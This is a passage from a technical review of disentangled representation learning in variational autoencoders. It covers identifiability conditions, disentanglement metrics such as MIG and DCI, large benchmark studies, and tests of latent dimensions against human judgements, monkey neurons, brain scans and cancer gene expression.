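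The method suits tables in which each column always represents the same thing, such as a gene or a film, but not photographs, in which the same pixel may show an ear in one image and the sky in another. Training is also slower, because every step runs the decoder once for each output. Moran and colleagues do not prove that training finds the solution their theorem describes.

### An extra observed variable

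Khemakhem and colleagues' solution, iVAE, requires a second observation u for each data point, such as its time or class. The prior can then vary with u. The latent dimensions must be independent once u is known, but they may be correlated across the whole dataset.

For example, suppose a recording has two segments. In the first, both latent dimensions have variance 1, so rotating them by 45° changes nothing. In the second, their variances are 4 and 1, and the same rotation makes both variances 2.5 and the covariance −1.5. The rotated dimensions are then no longer independent within the second segment, which the model doesn't allow.

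Changes in the mean alone are not enough to identify the dimensions. If both segments have variances of 1 and only the means differ, the rotated dimensions are still independent in each segment, with rotated means. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that no amount of Gaussian data can distinguish them from the original dimensions. This matters for experiments on cells, where researchers might expect a treatment mainly to raise or lower a program's average activity. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes a version of iVAE in which only the means change, and notes that an extra variable can identify the latent dimensions up to a linear transformation, which can still mix them.

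The theorem also requires a decoder that never maps two different codes to the same output, and enough different values of u. If only the variances change, five latent dimensions need at least six segments, and the variances must change in sufficiently different ways. If the means and variances both change, five dimensions need at least eleven segments.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on simulated data with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. Each source was Gaussian within a segment, with parameters that varied randomly between segments. A neural network mixed the sources, and the researchers added a little noise. They matched each latent dimension to the source it correlated with best and averaged the correlations. The average was above 95% for iVAE. An ordinary VAE, beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE failed to recover the sources, although they had the same number of latent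 dimensions.

This is strong evidence that the added information can be decisive, but the researchers generated the data to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which real data may not meet. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists what the guarantee requires in practice: an infinitely flexible model, an encoder that can represent the true distribution of the latent values, infinite data, and training that reaches the global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete data after finding an error in the proof. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to gene counts, though their experiments suggested that the method might also work on discrete data.

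Class labels can serve as the extra variable without describing the factors. In *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022), the labels are diseases and the factors are visible features of an X-ray, such as the shape of the heart. If these features vary independently among patients with the same disease, and their distribution changes enough between diseases, the model recovers them up to order and scale. The proof assumes infinite data and the correct number of latent dimensions. A second encoder, trained with the same decoder, lets the model work on new, unlabelled X-rays.

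### Pairs that share some factors

Pairs of related images can also provide the missing information. Suppose two images of a disc have true latent values (1, 0) and (1, 2), so the discs have the same size but different brightness. After the 45° rotation, the values become (0.71, −0.71) and (2.12, 0.71), which differ on both dimensions. Requiring a model to represent each pair with as few differing dimensions as possible therefore rules out the rotated axes.

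*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) studies pairs of this kind, which share the values of some factors and differ in others. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) adds that nobody needs to know which factors a pair shares, or how many. For example, two moments in a video of a robot arm could form a pair if one joint and the background colour changed between them. The pairs still need enough variety. If the joint and the background always changed together, the pairs would provide no basis for putting them in separate dimensions.

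Other kinds of weak supervision require more from the person collecting the data. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analysed three: labels for some of the factors, pairs of images known to match on a given factor, and pairs in which one image is known to have more of a factor than the other. Their theory predicts which factors each kind of supervision can separate, and their experiments confirmed both the guarantees and the limits.

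### Known actions

Scientists often know which experiment produced each measurement. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge to separate the hidden properties of a physical system. The model has two encoders. One takes an observation of the system and outputs the mean of each latent dimension. The other takes the action, such as switching on an electric field, and outputs the amount of noise on each dimension. The decoder then predicts the result of the action. Because the KL term rewards noise, the model learns to add it to every dimension that isn't needed for the prediction.

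Suppose researchers can measure an object's weight, which depends only on its mass, and the force on it in an electric field, which depends only on its charge. If they can take each measurement alone or both together, a representation that uses as few dimensions as possible to predict each result must separate mass from charge. If they can only weigh the object or take both measurements together, the representation must still isolate mass, but the other dimension could equally well be charge or the sum of mass and charge.

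The general theorem guarantees that the dimensions shared by several actions are separate from all the others. It assumes that each result determines the latent values it depends on, and that those values can vary freely. In a simulation with four factors, one action depended on factors 1 and 2, and the other on factors 2, 3 and 4. Over 20 training runs, the model separated the shared factor 2 almost completely, and better than four other VAEs did. It separated the other factors much less cleanly, which is consistent with the theorem because the two actions did not share them.

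The factors the model finds also depend on the available actions. In another simulation, one action struck a charged particle with a heavier object and the other applied an electric field. The model learned one dimension for mass and one for the ratio of charge to mass, rather than charge itself, because that ratio alone determines how the particle accelerates in the field. With a strong magnetic field added in the background, both trajectories depended on mass and charge, and both latent dimensions mixed the two.

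## How is disentanglement measured, and how reliable are the scores?

Researchers can test directly whether a model has recovered the generative factors only if they know those factors. Most disentanglement scores therefore apply to synthetic datasets such as dSprites, which include the factor values for every image. The scores usually use the encoder's means as the latent values. They range from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, and higher is better.

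### Holding one factor fixed

Higgins and colleagues proposed the beta-VAE score together with the model. It has four steps:

1. Choose a factor at random, such as size.
2. Generate many pairs of images. The two images in a pair have the same size, and their other factors vary at random.
3. Encode the images, take the absolute difference between the two means on each latent dimension, and average it over the pairs.
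4. Train a linear classifier to name the shared factor from these average differences.

The score is the classifier's accuracy on new batches. If one latent dimension represents only size, its average difference is zero whenever size is the shared factor, which makes the classifier's task easy.

Kim and Mnih found that a model can get a perfect score without representing every factor. They trained a beta-VAE on dSprites that captured horizontal position, vertical position and size but ignored rotation, and it scored 100% on these four factors. When none of the differences for the three captured factors was close to zero, the classifier could infer that the shared factor was rotation. The classifier can also combine several latent dimensions, so a factor doesn't need its own dimension. The score also depended on how long they trained the classifier.

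Their FactorVAE score replaces the linear classifier with a simpler rule. For a batch of images that share factor k, it finds the latent dimension that varies least:

j* = argminⱼ Var(μⱼ) / sⱼ²,

where Var(μⱼ) is the variance within the batch and sⱼ is the dimension's standard deviation over the whole dataset. Each dimension is then matched to the factor for which it most often varies least, and the score is the share of batches in which this match gives the right factor. A model that separated three of four factors perfectly and ignored the fourth would score 75%, because its three dimensions would already be matched to other factors.

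The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.444 in Kim and Mnih's experiments. The FactorVAE score is still used, for example in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026).

### The mutual information gap and DCI

Other scores measure how much each latent dimension reveals about each factor, and then reduce the resulting table to one number. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor vₖ, it compares the two latent dimensions that share the most information with that factor:

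MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ)] / H(vₖ).

K is the number of factors, H(vₖ) is the entropy of the factor, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the latent dimensions that share the most and second-most information with it. For example, a factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. If it shares 1.5 bits with the first dimension and 0.3 with the second, its gap is (1.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6. Chen and colleagues subtract the second value because rotating the latent space spreads a factor over several dimensions, which narrows the gap.

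DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which Eastwood and Williams proposed as three separate measures in 2018. The disentanglement part starts by predicting each factor from all the latent dimensions. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), for instance, trains boosted decision trees on 10,000 images and tests them on 5,000. The trees give an importance Rᵢⱼ to latent dimension i for predicting factor j. With M factors, the score is

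pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ,

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ (with logarithms to base M),

DCI = Σᵢ ρᵢ Dᵢ,

where ρᵢ is dimension i's share of the total importance. A dimension that matters for only one factor has Dᵢ = 1. With two factors, a dimension with importance shares of 0.9 and 0.1 has Dᵢ = 0.53, and one with equal shares has Dᵢ = 0.

MIG penalises a factor that occupies several dimensions, while DCI disentanglement penalises a dimension that holds several factors. Idealised codes for two independent factors show how far apart the scores can be:

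| Code | MIG | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor has its own dimension | 1 | 1 |
| One dimension encodes both factors | 1 | 0 |
| Each factor has two identical dimensions | 0 | 1 |

The middle row is possible because a single number can encode both factors. If each factor has four values, 16 different values of that number are enough to identify every combination.

Trained models show the same conflict. *From Core to Detail* (2026) compares VAEs with entropy-ordered flows, a type of invertible network. On 3DShapes, one flow had the highest DCI score of all the models (0.52, against 0.42 for β-TCVAE), but three VAEs had a higher MIG. The flow spread each colour evenly over a pair of latent dimensions, which lowers MIG but not DCI. A beta-VAE that represents rotation by its sine and cosine, as Higgins and colleagues' dSprites model appeared to, would also have a lower MIG for this reason.

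### The 2017 benchmark

Higgins and colleagues used their score to compare models on dSprites, with horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation as the factors. Guessing among these four factors would score 25%.

| Representation | Beta-VAE score |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| DC-IGN (partly supervised) | 99.3% |
| Beta-VAE (β = 4) | 99.23% |
| First ten principal components | 84.9% |
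| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% |
| Independent component analysis | 42.03% |

Beta-VAE scored far higher than the ordinary VAE and matched DC-IGN, which was trained with information about the generative factors. But PCA, whose components generally don't match those factors, also beat the ordinary VAE by 23 percentage points.

PCA's score probably comes mostly from position. In a separate test, a linear classifier predicted the exact horizontal position out of 32 possibilities. It was correct for 61% of images when given the principal components, 52% when given beta-VAE's latent dimensions and 17% when given the ordinary VAE's. For rotation, which has 40 possible values, it was correct for only 6% of images when given the principal components. Two of the benchmark's four factors are positions, so a classifier would score 75% if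 it always identified the shared factor when that factor was a position, and guessed between size and rotation otherwise.

The linear classifier can detect a shared position even if no single component represents position by itself. If two images share a horizontal position, the components that vary mainly from left to right differ less than usual, and the classifier can add up these small differences. Chen and colleagues therefore list the beta-VAE score as unable to detect whether factors lie along single latent dimensions. In the ordinary VAE, almost every dimension mixed at least two factors, so holding one factor fixed left a less distinct pattern.

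The benchmark scores are therefore good evidence that raising β changed how the model encoded the factors, but weaker evidence that each factor got its own dimension. Higgins and colleagues also discarded the lower half of each model's scores, to exclude a few runs that had diverged. Each model had thirty scores, from ten trained copies scored three times each. The reported margin of ±0.1 points for beta-VAE is thus a poor guide to how a single new training run would score.

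### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues measured this variation between runs in 2019. They compared six methods: beta-VAE, a variant of it with a rising capacity target, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, and two versions of DIP-VAE, which penalises covariance between latent dimensions. They ran each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 combinations. The datasets were dSprites, three variants of it with added colour, noise or a painted background, 3DShapes, one set of car images and one of toy images. All models had the same network design and ten latent dimensions.

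No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a poor penalty strength and a lucky seed often beat one with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed. The researchers fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values, but tuning would not remove the differences between seeds.

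To test whether good settings carry over, they then took the highest-scoring settings from one situation, trained a model with a new seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the model with the chosen settings did at least as well, in the original study and in the extended journal version.

| What changed besides the seed | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.7% | 81.9% |
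| The disentanglement score | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| The dataset | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Both | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Tuning a model on dSprites and then applying the settings to unlabelled photographs corresponds to the last two rows, where the tuning hardly helps.

Reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and total correlation can be computed without labels, but they showed no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. This fits the impossibility theorem.

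Another finding is that, for most methods, a stronger penalty made the sampled latent values less dependent on each other but made the encoder's means more dependent. Sampling noise can hide a correlation between the means. Suppose the means of two latent dimensions have a variance of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.8 to each. The samples then have a correlation of only 0.16 and, assuming Gaussian distributions, a total correlation of 0.01 nats, compared with 0.51 for the means. Biologists and other users normally analyse the means, so a low total correlation during training doesn't guarantee that the dimensions they look at are independent.

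The researchers also tested whether disentangled models need fewer labels for later tasks. For each model, they trained classifiers to predict the factors, then divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The researchers caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so this is a weak test of what good disentanglement could offer.

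### When the scores disagree

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to eight datasets and more than 14,000 models. Most scores were strongly correlated with each other on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mildly on the other datasets.

The choice of metric can determine which of two models appears more disentangled. In latent traversals, a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE trained on 3DShapes looked about equally disentangled, with the DIP-VAE arguably slightly better. The FactorVAE's MIG was twice as high (0.66 versus 0.33), but its DCI score was lower (0.77 versus 0.94).

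The scores disagree partly because they use different definitions of disentanglement and partly because they estimate the table of relationships between dimensions and factors in different ways. When the researchers applied the same formula to tables based on mutual information, decision trees or linear classifiers, the ranking of the models often changed. They recommend the DCI formula, ideally with both the mutual information and decision tree tables. Repeated calculations gave fairly stable scores with 10,000 labelled examples, but much less stable scores with 100.

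In later comparisons, the best model can also depend on the metric. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), a version of DIP-VAE had the highest DCI and FactorVAE scores on 3DShapes, while beta-VAE had the highest MIG. These results came from only three seeds.

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on codes they built directly from known factors, without training any models, so any error had to come from the score. DCI's disentanglement score was perfect even when the code had lost nine of ten factors, because it measures whether each dimension is specific to one factor, not whether every factor is present.

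Correlated factors made some scores too low and others too high. DCI fell even for codes with one dimension per factor, because a dimension that records one factor also helps to predict any factor correlated with it. The mean correlation coefficient, which matches each factor to the latent dimension it correlates with best, rose as high as 0.97 for codes that mixed the factors. These errors matter for gene expression because gene programs are often correlated. Having more latent dimensions than factors also distorted both scores. Most practical models have extra dimensions, since nobody knows the right number in advance.

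### Evaluation without known factors

Real datasets rarely come with a list of their generative factors. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* introduces a model called bfVAE, along with tools for examining latent dimensions without such a list. The model minimises

−E[log p(x|z)] + β |KL − C| + γ TC,

where C is a capacity target that rises during training and TC is the total correlation. It combines three penalties from earlier models. Setting γ and C to zero gives beta-VAE, and setting β = 1 and C = 0 gives FactorVAE.

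The main tool is a numerical form of latent traversal. For each data point, it varies one latent dimension at a time, holding the others fixed, and calculates the variance of each output variable over the decoded steps. Averaging over many data points gives a table with one entry for each pair of output variable and latent dimension. For a linear decoder, each entry is the squared loading wᵢⱼ² times the variance of the steps. For a nonlinear decoder, each entry is an average sensitivity, which can hide differences in a dimension's effect across the latent space. The table also doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative.

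The other tool is a sparse regression that predicts each latent dimension's mean from the input variables. It splits the coefficient of variable i for dimension k into a specific part dₖᵢ and a shared part bₖᵢ, and adds the penalty

λ_D Σₖ Σᵢ |dₖᵢ| + λ_B Σᵢ maxₖ |bₖᵢ|.

For each variable, the penalty on the shared part counts only the largest coefficient, so a variable related to many dimensions tends to be placed in the shared part. The specific coefficients show which variables distinguish one dimension from the others. Unlike the traversal table, this method describes the encoder, and only its linear behaviour. It also needs far more computing time when there are many variables, and the researchers could not run it on 20,264 genes or on colour photographs.

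### Matching dimensions across runs

Latent dimension 1 in one training run may correspond to dimension 3 in another. The bfVAE paper therefore aligns the runs before averaging their tables:

1. In each run, separate the informative dimensions from the unused ones by their KL terms.
2. Take the run with the most informative dimensions as the reference.
3. Correlate each informative dimension's row in the table with the rows of the reference run.
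4. Match the most strongly correlated pair, remove both dimensions, and repeat until no remaining correlation exceeds a threshold.

The averaged table can look cleaner than any single model's table, because averaging smooths out effects that appear in only a few runs. Anyone using one trained model still needs to look at that model's table.

The paper also condenses the table into a separation index from 0 to 1. Let A_k be the row for dimension k, with all entries positive or zero. The separation of two rows is

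Σᵢ |Aₖᵢ − Aⱼᵢ| / Σᵢ (Aₖᵢ + Aⱼᵢ),

which is 1 if no variable responds to both dimensions and 0 if the rows are identical. The index is a weighted average over all pairs, reduced if few variables have strong effects or if most of the effects belong to one dimension.

If the dataset contained only the seven genes in the previous section's example, with gene G in both programs, the true loadings would have an index of 0.75 and the rotated ones 0.22, so the true dimensions correctly score higher. But suppose there are only two genes, and one program raises both while another raises the first and lowers the second. The true dimensions then have an index of 0, since each affects both genes equally strongly. Rotating them by 45° gives each gene its own dimension and an index of 1. The index therefore measures how little the dimensions overlap, and a high score indicates correct dimensions only if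 the real factors affect mostly different variables. The paper calls the index a non-causal stand-in for disentanglement.

### How bfVAE performed

The researchers compared bfVAE with five other VAEs, training each model ten times (five times on CelebA). The table below uses the traversal-based index. The errors are ℓ2 reconstruction errors per data point on test data, and they can be compared only within a row. FA15 and FA100 are simulated tables with 15 and 100 variables, and the football data are match statistics from the 2018 World Cup.

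| Dataset | Index, bfVAE | Index, beta-VAE | Index, VAE | Error, bfVAE | Error, beta-VAE | Error, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA15 | 0.891 | 0.366 | 0.544 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 2.18 |
| FA100 | 0.913 | 0.252 | 0.866 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 1.35 |
| Football | 0.132 | 0.197 | 0.031 | 2.84 | 2.75 | 3.53 |
| Tumour gene expression | 0.081 | 0.056 | 0.052 | 105.5 | 104.9 | 105.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.184 | 0.053 | 0.078 | 3.10 | 5.11 | 3.28 |
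| CelebA | 0.116 | 0 | 0.029 | 11.07 | 19.58 | 10.16 |

bfVAE had both a higher index and a lower error than the ordinary VAE on four of the six datasets. Beta-VAE reconstructed better than bfVAE on FA15, the football data and the gene expression data, although the last two differences were small. It also did so on a seventh dataset, of white wines (1.52 against 2.03), where it had the higher traversal-based index as well.

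The paper concludes that bfVAE offers the best overall trade-off. Part of this advantage may come from having three adjustable settings instead of beta-VAE's one. The comparison is hard to interpret because beta-VAE's error on FA15 was less than a third of the ordinary VAE's. With ideal training, a β above 1 should not lower the error, so either the chosen β was below 1 or the models did not train equally well.

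The simulated datasets have known factors, so the researchers could check the index against established scores. bfVAE came first or tied for first on both the beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores. The index did not always rise with these scores, although the paper describes the relationship as consistently monotonic. On FA15, one version of DIP-VAE had a higher index than the ordinary VAE (0.633 against 0.544) but a lower beta-VAE score (0.84 against 0.96).

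On the gene expression data, every model's index was below 0.1. The paper attributes this to genes that take part in several biological processes. A low index may therefore reflect the biology rather than a failure of the model, so the index is useful only for comparing models on the same data.

### Checking a trained model across seeds

Repeated training can show whether a latent dimension is reproducible. It can't show that the dimension is meaningful, since PCA finds the same components every time. A practical check could go as follows:

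1. Train at least ten copies of the model that differ only in their random seed, and keep all of them in the results, including the poor ones.
2. For each copy, record the reconstruction error on held-out data and the KL term of each latent dimension. Set aside the dimensions with a KL term near zero.
3. Make a traversal table for each copy. For a linear decoder, use the loadings after any correction for batch normalisation.
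4. Match the informative dimensions across copies by correlating their rows. Ignore the sign when comparing loadings, and leave a dimension unmatched if no correlation is high.
5. Count how many copies contain each dimension. One that appears in nine of ten is worth interpreting, while one that appears in two may be an accident of training.
6. If some factors are known, calculate both MIG and DCI for every copy, and check the full table for missing factors. Score PCA and an untrained encoder in the same way for comparison.
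7. Report the median and range of each score, and choose the copy to use by a rule set before looking at the results.

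## Do the latent dimensions match features that people recognise?

Even if a latent dimension reappears in every training run, showing what it means requires evidence from outside the model, such as people's judgements, brain recordings, or measurements not used in training.

### Models that people can operate

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people a target image and one slider for each latent dimension. Moving a slider immediately changed a second image, generated by the decoder, and participants tried to make it match the target. Someone who knows what each slider does should be able to do this quickly instead of having to experiment. Participants could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds (45 for handwritten digits).

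Two of the datasets, dSprites and Sinelines, had known factors. Each curve in Sinelines is the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. For each of these two datasets, 15 paid online participants used a plain autoencoder, an ordinary VAE and a decoder controlled by the true factors. On the digits, a separate group of 15 used each model. One β-TCVAE also learned from the digits' labels, and InfoGAN is a disentangling model but not a VAE. All the models in the table have five latent dimensions.

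| Dataset | Model | Squared error | DCI | MIG | Targets matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 6.5 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| | VAE | 8.1 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| | True factors | 8.9 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| | VAE | 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| | True factors | 0.0 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| Digits | Autoencoder | 15.5 | – | – | 38% |
| | VAE | 16.2 | – | – | 40% |
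| | InfoGAN | – | – | – | 51% |
| | β-TCVAE | 25.4 | – | – | 62% |
| | β-TCVAE with labels | 20.8 | – | – | 73% |

On both synthetic datasets, the models ranked in the same order by disentanglement score as by participants' success. But there were only three models per dataset, and the two VAEs had the same DCI score even though participants rated the dSprites one much harder to use (6.2 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale). One participant found that two of its sliders moved the shape diagonally.

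The digits have no list of true factors, so Ross and colleagues could not compute the scores for them. β-TCVAE reconstructed worst, yet people operated it better than the autoencoder. This difference is only suggestive, because success varied widely between participants and the difference would not be significant after the study's correction for 435 statistical tests. The ordinary VAE was barely easier to use than the autoencoder. The study did not include beta-VAE itself.

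Poor reconstruction does not explain all the results. Ross and colleagues considered whether a model that reconstructs poorly may produce less varied images, which could make a target easier to reach by luck. However, the β-TCVAE with labels had a lower error than the one without and was still easier to use, and the true-factor model for Sinelines had no error.

Ten students also did the digit task while thinking aloud, and could type a name for each slider. Those who used the five-dimensional model with labels largely agreed on some names. For one slider they wrote "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation" and "rotate", among others. For a slider of the unlabelled β-TCVAE, students wrote "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0", which suggests that the slider changed the stroke and the digit together.

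Ross and colleagues compared the slider task with a simpler test, in which people looked at example images and guessed whether a latent value was low, medium or high. This test did not reliably distinguish the true factors from the autoencoder's dimensions. On Sinelines, with example images grouped by latent value, people answered 81% of questions correctly for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. Participants who thought aloud said that they matched pictures by eye, without working out what the dimension meant. The true factors also included rotation, whose lowest and highest values look almost the same, so people could understand it and still guess wrong. A person's score on this test is therefore weak evidence of whether they understand a dimension.

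Some disentanglement metrics agree poorly with what people see. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) trained models on dSprites that scored almost perfectly on the original beta-VAE metric, but in their latent traversals, generally only two of the five dimensions looked well learned, and even those might have mixed factors.

### Neurons that respond to faces

Monkeys have patches of visual cortex in which many neurons respond mainly to faces. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared beta-VAE's latent dimensions with existing recordings from 159 such neurons in two macaques. The macaques had viewed 2,100 photographs of faces, and the researchers trained the models on mirror images of nearly the same set.

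For each neuron, they fitted a sparse regression that predicted its firing rate from all the latent dimensions. They then calculated an alignment score, which is high if a single dimension carries most of the regression weight and low if the weight is spread evenly. Beta-VAE's average score was higher than that of every baseline:

- a plain autoencoder and an ordinary VAE
- PCA and independent component analysis
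- a classifier with the same encoder as beta-VAE
- VGG-Face, a larger network trained to recognise people
- the active appearance model, a partly handmade face model that relies on 80 landmarks placed on each photograph.

Beta-VAE also scored about as well as random subsets of the neurons themselves, which the researchers used as a ceiling.

These scores are averages, so they don't show how many neurons matched a single dimension. For around 10% of the neurons (about 16), one beta-VAE dimension explained more than half as much variance as all 50 dimensions of the best active appearance model, which is the closest figure to a count. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing*, also note that only a handful of the macaque neurons aligned closely with single dimensions.

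As a control, Higgins and colleagues replaced the real neurons with random weighted averages of them, and beta-VAE's alignment fell sharply. The match therefore depends on what individual neurons do, which a comparison of whole populations could miss. As further evidence, they predicted beta-VAE's latent values from just 12 neurons and decoded them into recognisable images of faces that the model had not seen in training. The ordinary VAE needed 27 neurons, and 300 people who ranked the images found no significant difference in quality between the two models.

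The way the researchers selected models may have helped beta-VAE. They trained 400 copies with different values of β and random seeds, and kept the 51 with the highest scores on a disentanglement measure that needs no labels. That measure had a correlation of 0.96 with neural alignment. They chose the ordinary VAEs by their ELBO and the autoencoders by reconstruction error, so neither group had a similar advantage.

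A match means that a neuron's firing rate and a latent dimension rise and fall together across these photographs. It does not show what either represents, because both could follow another feature that varies with the named feature. It also does not show that the brain learns by minimising anything like beta-VAE's objective, although Higgins and colleagues consider this plausible. Beta-VAE's dimensions covered only part of what the neurons encode, and most baselines contained more information about faces overall.

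The researchers tested the names of the dimensions separately. They showed 300 people traversals of 11 latent dimensions and asked them to choose from 17 options, such as "age", "smiling" and "none of the above". On average, 32% chose the most popular name, compared with 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 70%, and exceeded 30% for six of the 11 dimensions. Some disagreements were between similar features, such as eye size and eye distance. But people also disagreed about whether a dimension showed gender or hair length, so a neuron that matches a "gender" dimension might be responding to hair length.

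### From monkeys to human brain scans

Soulos and Isik used labelled dimensions to study the human brain. They trained 480 models on photographs of celebrities and selected a FactorVAE with 24 latent dimensions, again using the score that needs no labels. Each researcher then named dimensions by looking at traversals of 15 faces. They gave matching names to 14 dimensions, and only one of them named another two. They classed the remaining eight as entangled.

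They then tested the names against brain scans of four people who had each viewed about 8,000 faces. The researchers sorted the named dimensions into those relevant to a person's identity, such as skin tone and face width, and those irrelevant to it, such as lighting and head rotation. They predicted the latent values from each scan and used them to decide which of two faces the person had seen. The identity dimensions worked almost as well as all 24 together, and the irrelevant ones worked worst.

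This result supports the division into two groups, which the test could have contradicted. It is weaker evidence for the individual names, since swapping "skin tone" and "face width" would not change the accuracy. The name "smile" doesn't fully describe its dimension, which sometimes also added sunglasses, probably because celebrities in sunglasses tend to be smiling in the training photographs.

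### Cancer gene expression

Gene expression data have no complete list of generative factors, but researchers can compare latent dimensions with facts about the patients. Eltager, Abdelaal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benchmarking variational AutoEncoders on cancer transcriptomics data*, using the 5,000 most variable genes in 11,014 tumour samples from 33 cancer types. They tested three VAEs with disentanglement penalties (beta-VAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE) and three without (the ordinary VAE, an importance-weighted version called IWAE, and one with categorical latent values).

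The ten characteristics checked included age, gender, time to metastasis, immune cells in the tumour and six mutation signatures, which are patterns of DNA damage with particular causes. A characteristic counted as disentangled if it correlated with only one or two latent dimensions. With ten latent dimensions, beta-VAE, β-TCVAE and IWAE each disentangled two of the ten characteristics, while the ordinary VAE disentangled none. IWAE's result suggests that this modest success did not require a special penalty. With 100 or more dimensions, no model disentangled any of the characteristics.

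Two other scores were also low. One measures how much information about the input is unique to each dimension, and it stayed below 0.15 for every model. The other resembles the mutual information gap and stayed below 0.1.

Some of these low values may be due to the test rather than the models. The researchers counted any correlation above 0.1, which corresponds to only 1% of the variance, so several very weak links could make a characteristic fail. If gene expression contains little information about a patient's age, no code can have a large information gap for age. The mutation signatures SBS2 and SBS13 are known to occur in the same tumours because both involve the same family of enzymes, so the models may have been right to link them to the same latent dimensions.

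Eltager and colleagues conclude that disentanglement often comes with worse clustering. In their results, this is mainly because of the number of latent dimensions. Clusters matched the cancer types best with about 50 to 100 dimensions, where hardly any characteristic was disentangled. The disentanglement penalties themselves did not seem to harm clustering. β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE clustered best on average across training settings, and all six models did about equally well with their best settings. The researchers did not tune the strength of each model's penalty, so better values might exist.

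### Why beta-VAE failed on tables

In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked whether findings about image VAEs also hold for tables that mix numbers and categories. They trained five kinds of VAE on four tables and on dSprites, with three random seeds for each combination. All 75 models had ten latent dimensions.

The main measure, causal effect strength, is a numerical form of latent traversal. It is the average change in the decoder's output as one latent dimension varies across its normal range. If the effect is close to zero, the dimension has no visible meaning. The table compares the ordinary VAE with beta-VAE at β = 4.

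| Dataset | Inputs | Squared error, VAE | Squared error, beta-VAE | Effect, VAE | Effect, beta-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | about 100 | 0.477 | 0.951 | 0.078 | 0.0003 |
| Credit default | 23 | 0.246 | 0.523 | 0.160 | 0.087 |
| Bank marketing | about 50 | 0.297 | 0.791 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 0.361 | 0.867 | 0.173 | 0.056 |
| dSprites | 4,096 | 0.246 | 0.260 | 0.168 | 0.133 |

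On the income data, beta-VAE's latent dimensions had almost no effect on the output. On the wine data, where every column has a variance of 1, always predicting the average gives an error of about 1, and beta-VAE did not do much better. Across all 75 models, those with higher error tended to have latent dimensions with a weaker effect on the output (a correlation of −0.886).

Roy and colleagues attribute the failure to the columns of a table being less redundant than the pixels of an image. Neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so a few latent dimensions can describe an image. With a table, the same penalty removes more of what the decoder needs.

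With a noise variance of 1 and β = 4, the hand-solved linear model drops every component whose variance is below 4. The 11 wine columns have a total variance of 11, so the model could keep at most two components. In an image, moving a shape changes hundreds of pixels together, which gives position a much larger variance. But the number of inputs cannot be the whole explanation, because the income data have more columns than the wine data and their dimensions collapsed more completely.

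A smaller β might avoid the problem, but the study tested only one value. Other disentangling models did not fail in the same way, and DIP-VAE had a lower error than the ordinary VAE on three of the four tables. The dSprites figures also need caution, because every model's error was about 0.25. Most of each image is black, so an entirely black prediction would have an error well below 0.1 if the pixel values were 0 and 1. Either the researchers rescaled the pixels or the image models reconstructed poorly.

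The study also tested whether latent dimensions match groupings that people recognise. For the income data, the researchers sorted the columns into demographics, education, employment and finance. A modularity score measured how far each latent dimension responded to only one group, with 1 as the maximum. It averaged 0.092 on the tables and 0.125 on dSprites. When the researchers assigned inputs to groups at random, the average over all 75 models fell only from 0.099 to 0.080. The meaningful groups fitted slightly better than random ones, but these results don't justify naming any dimension after a group.

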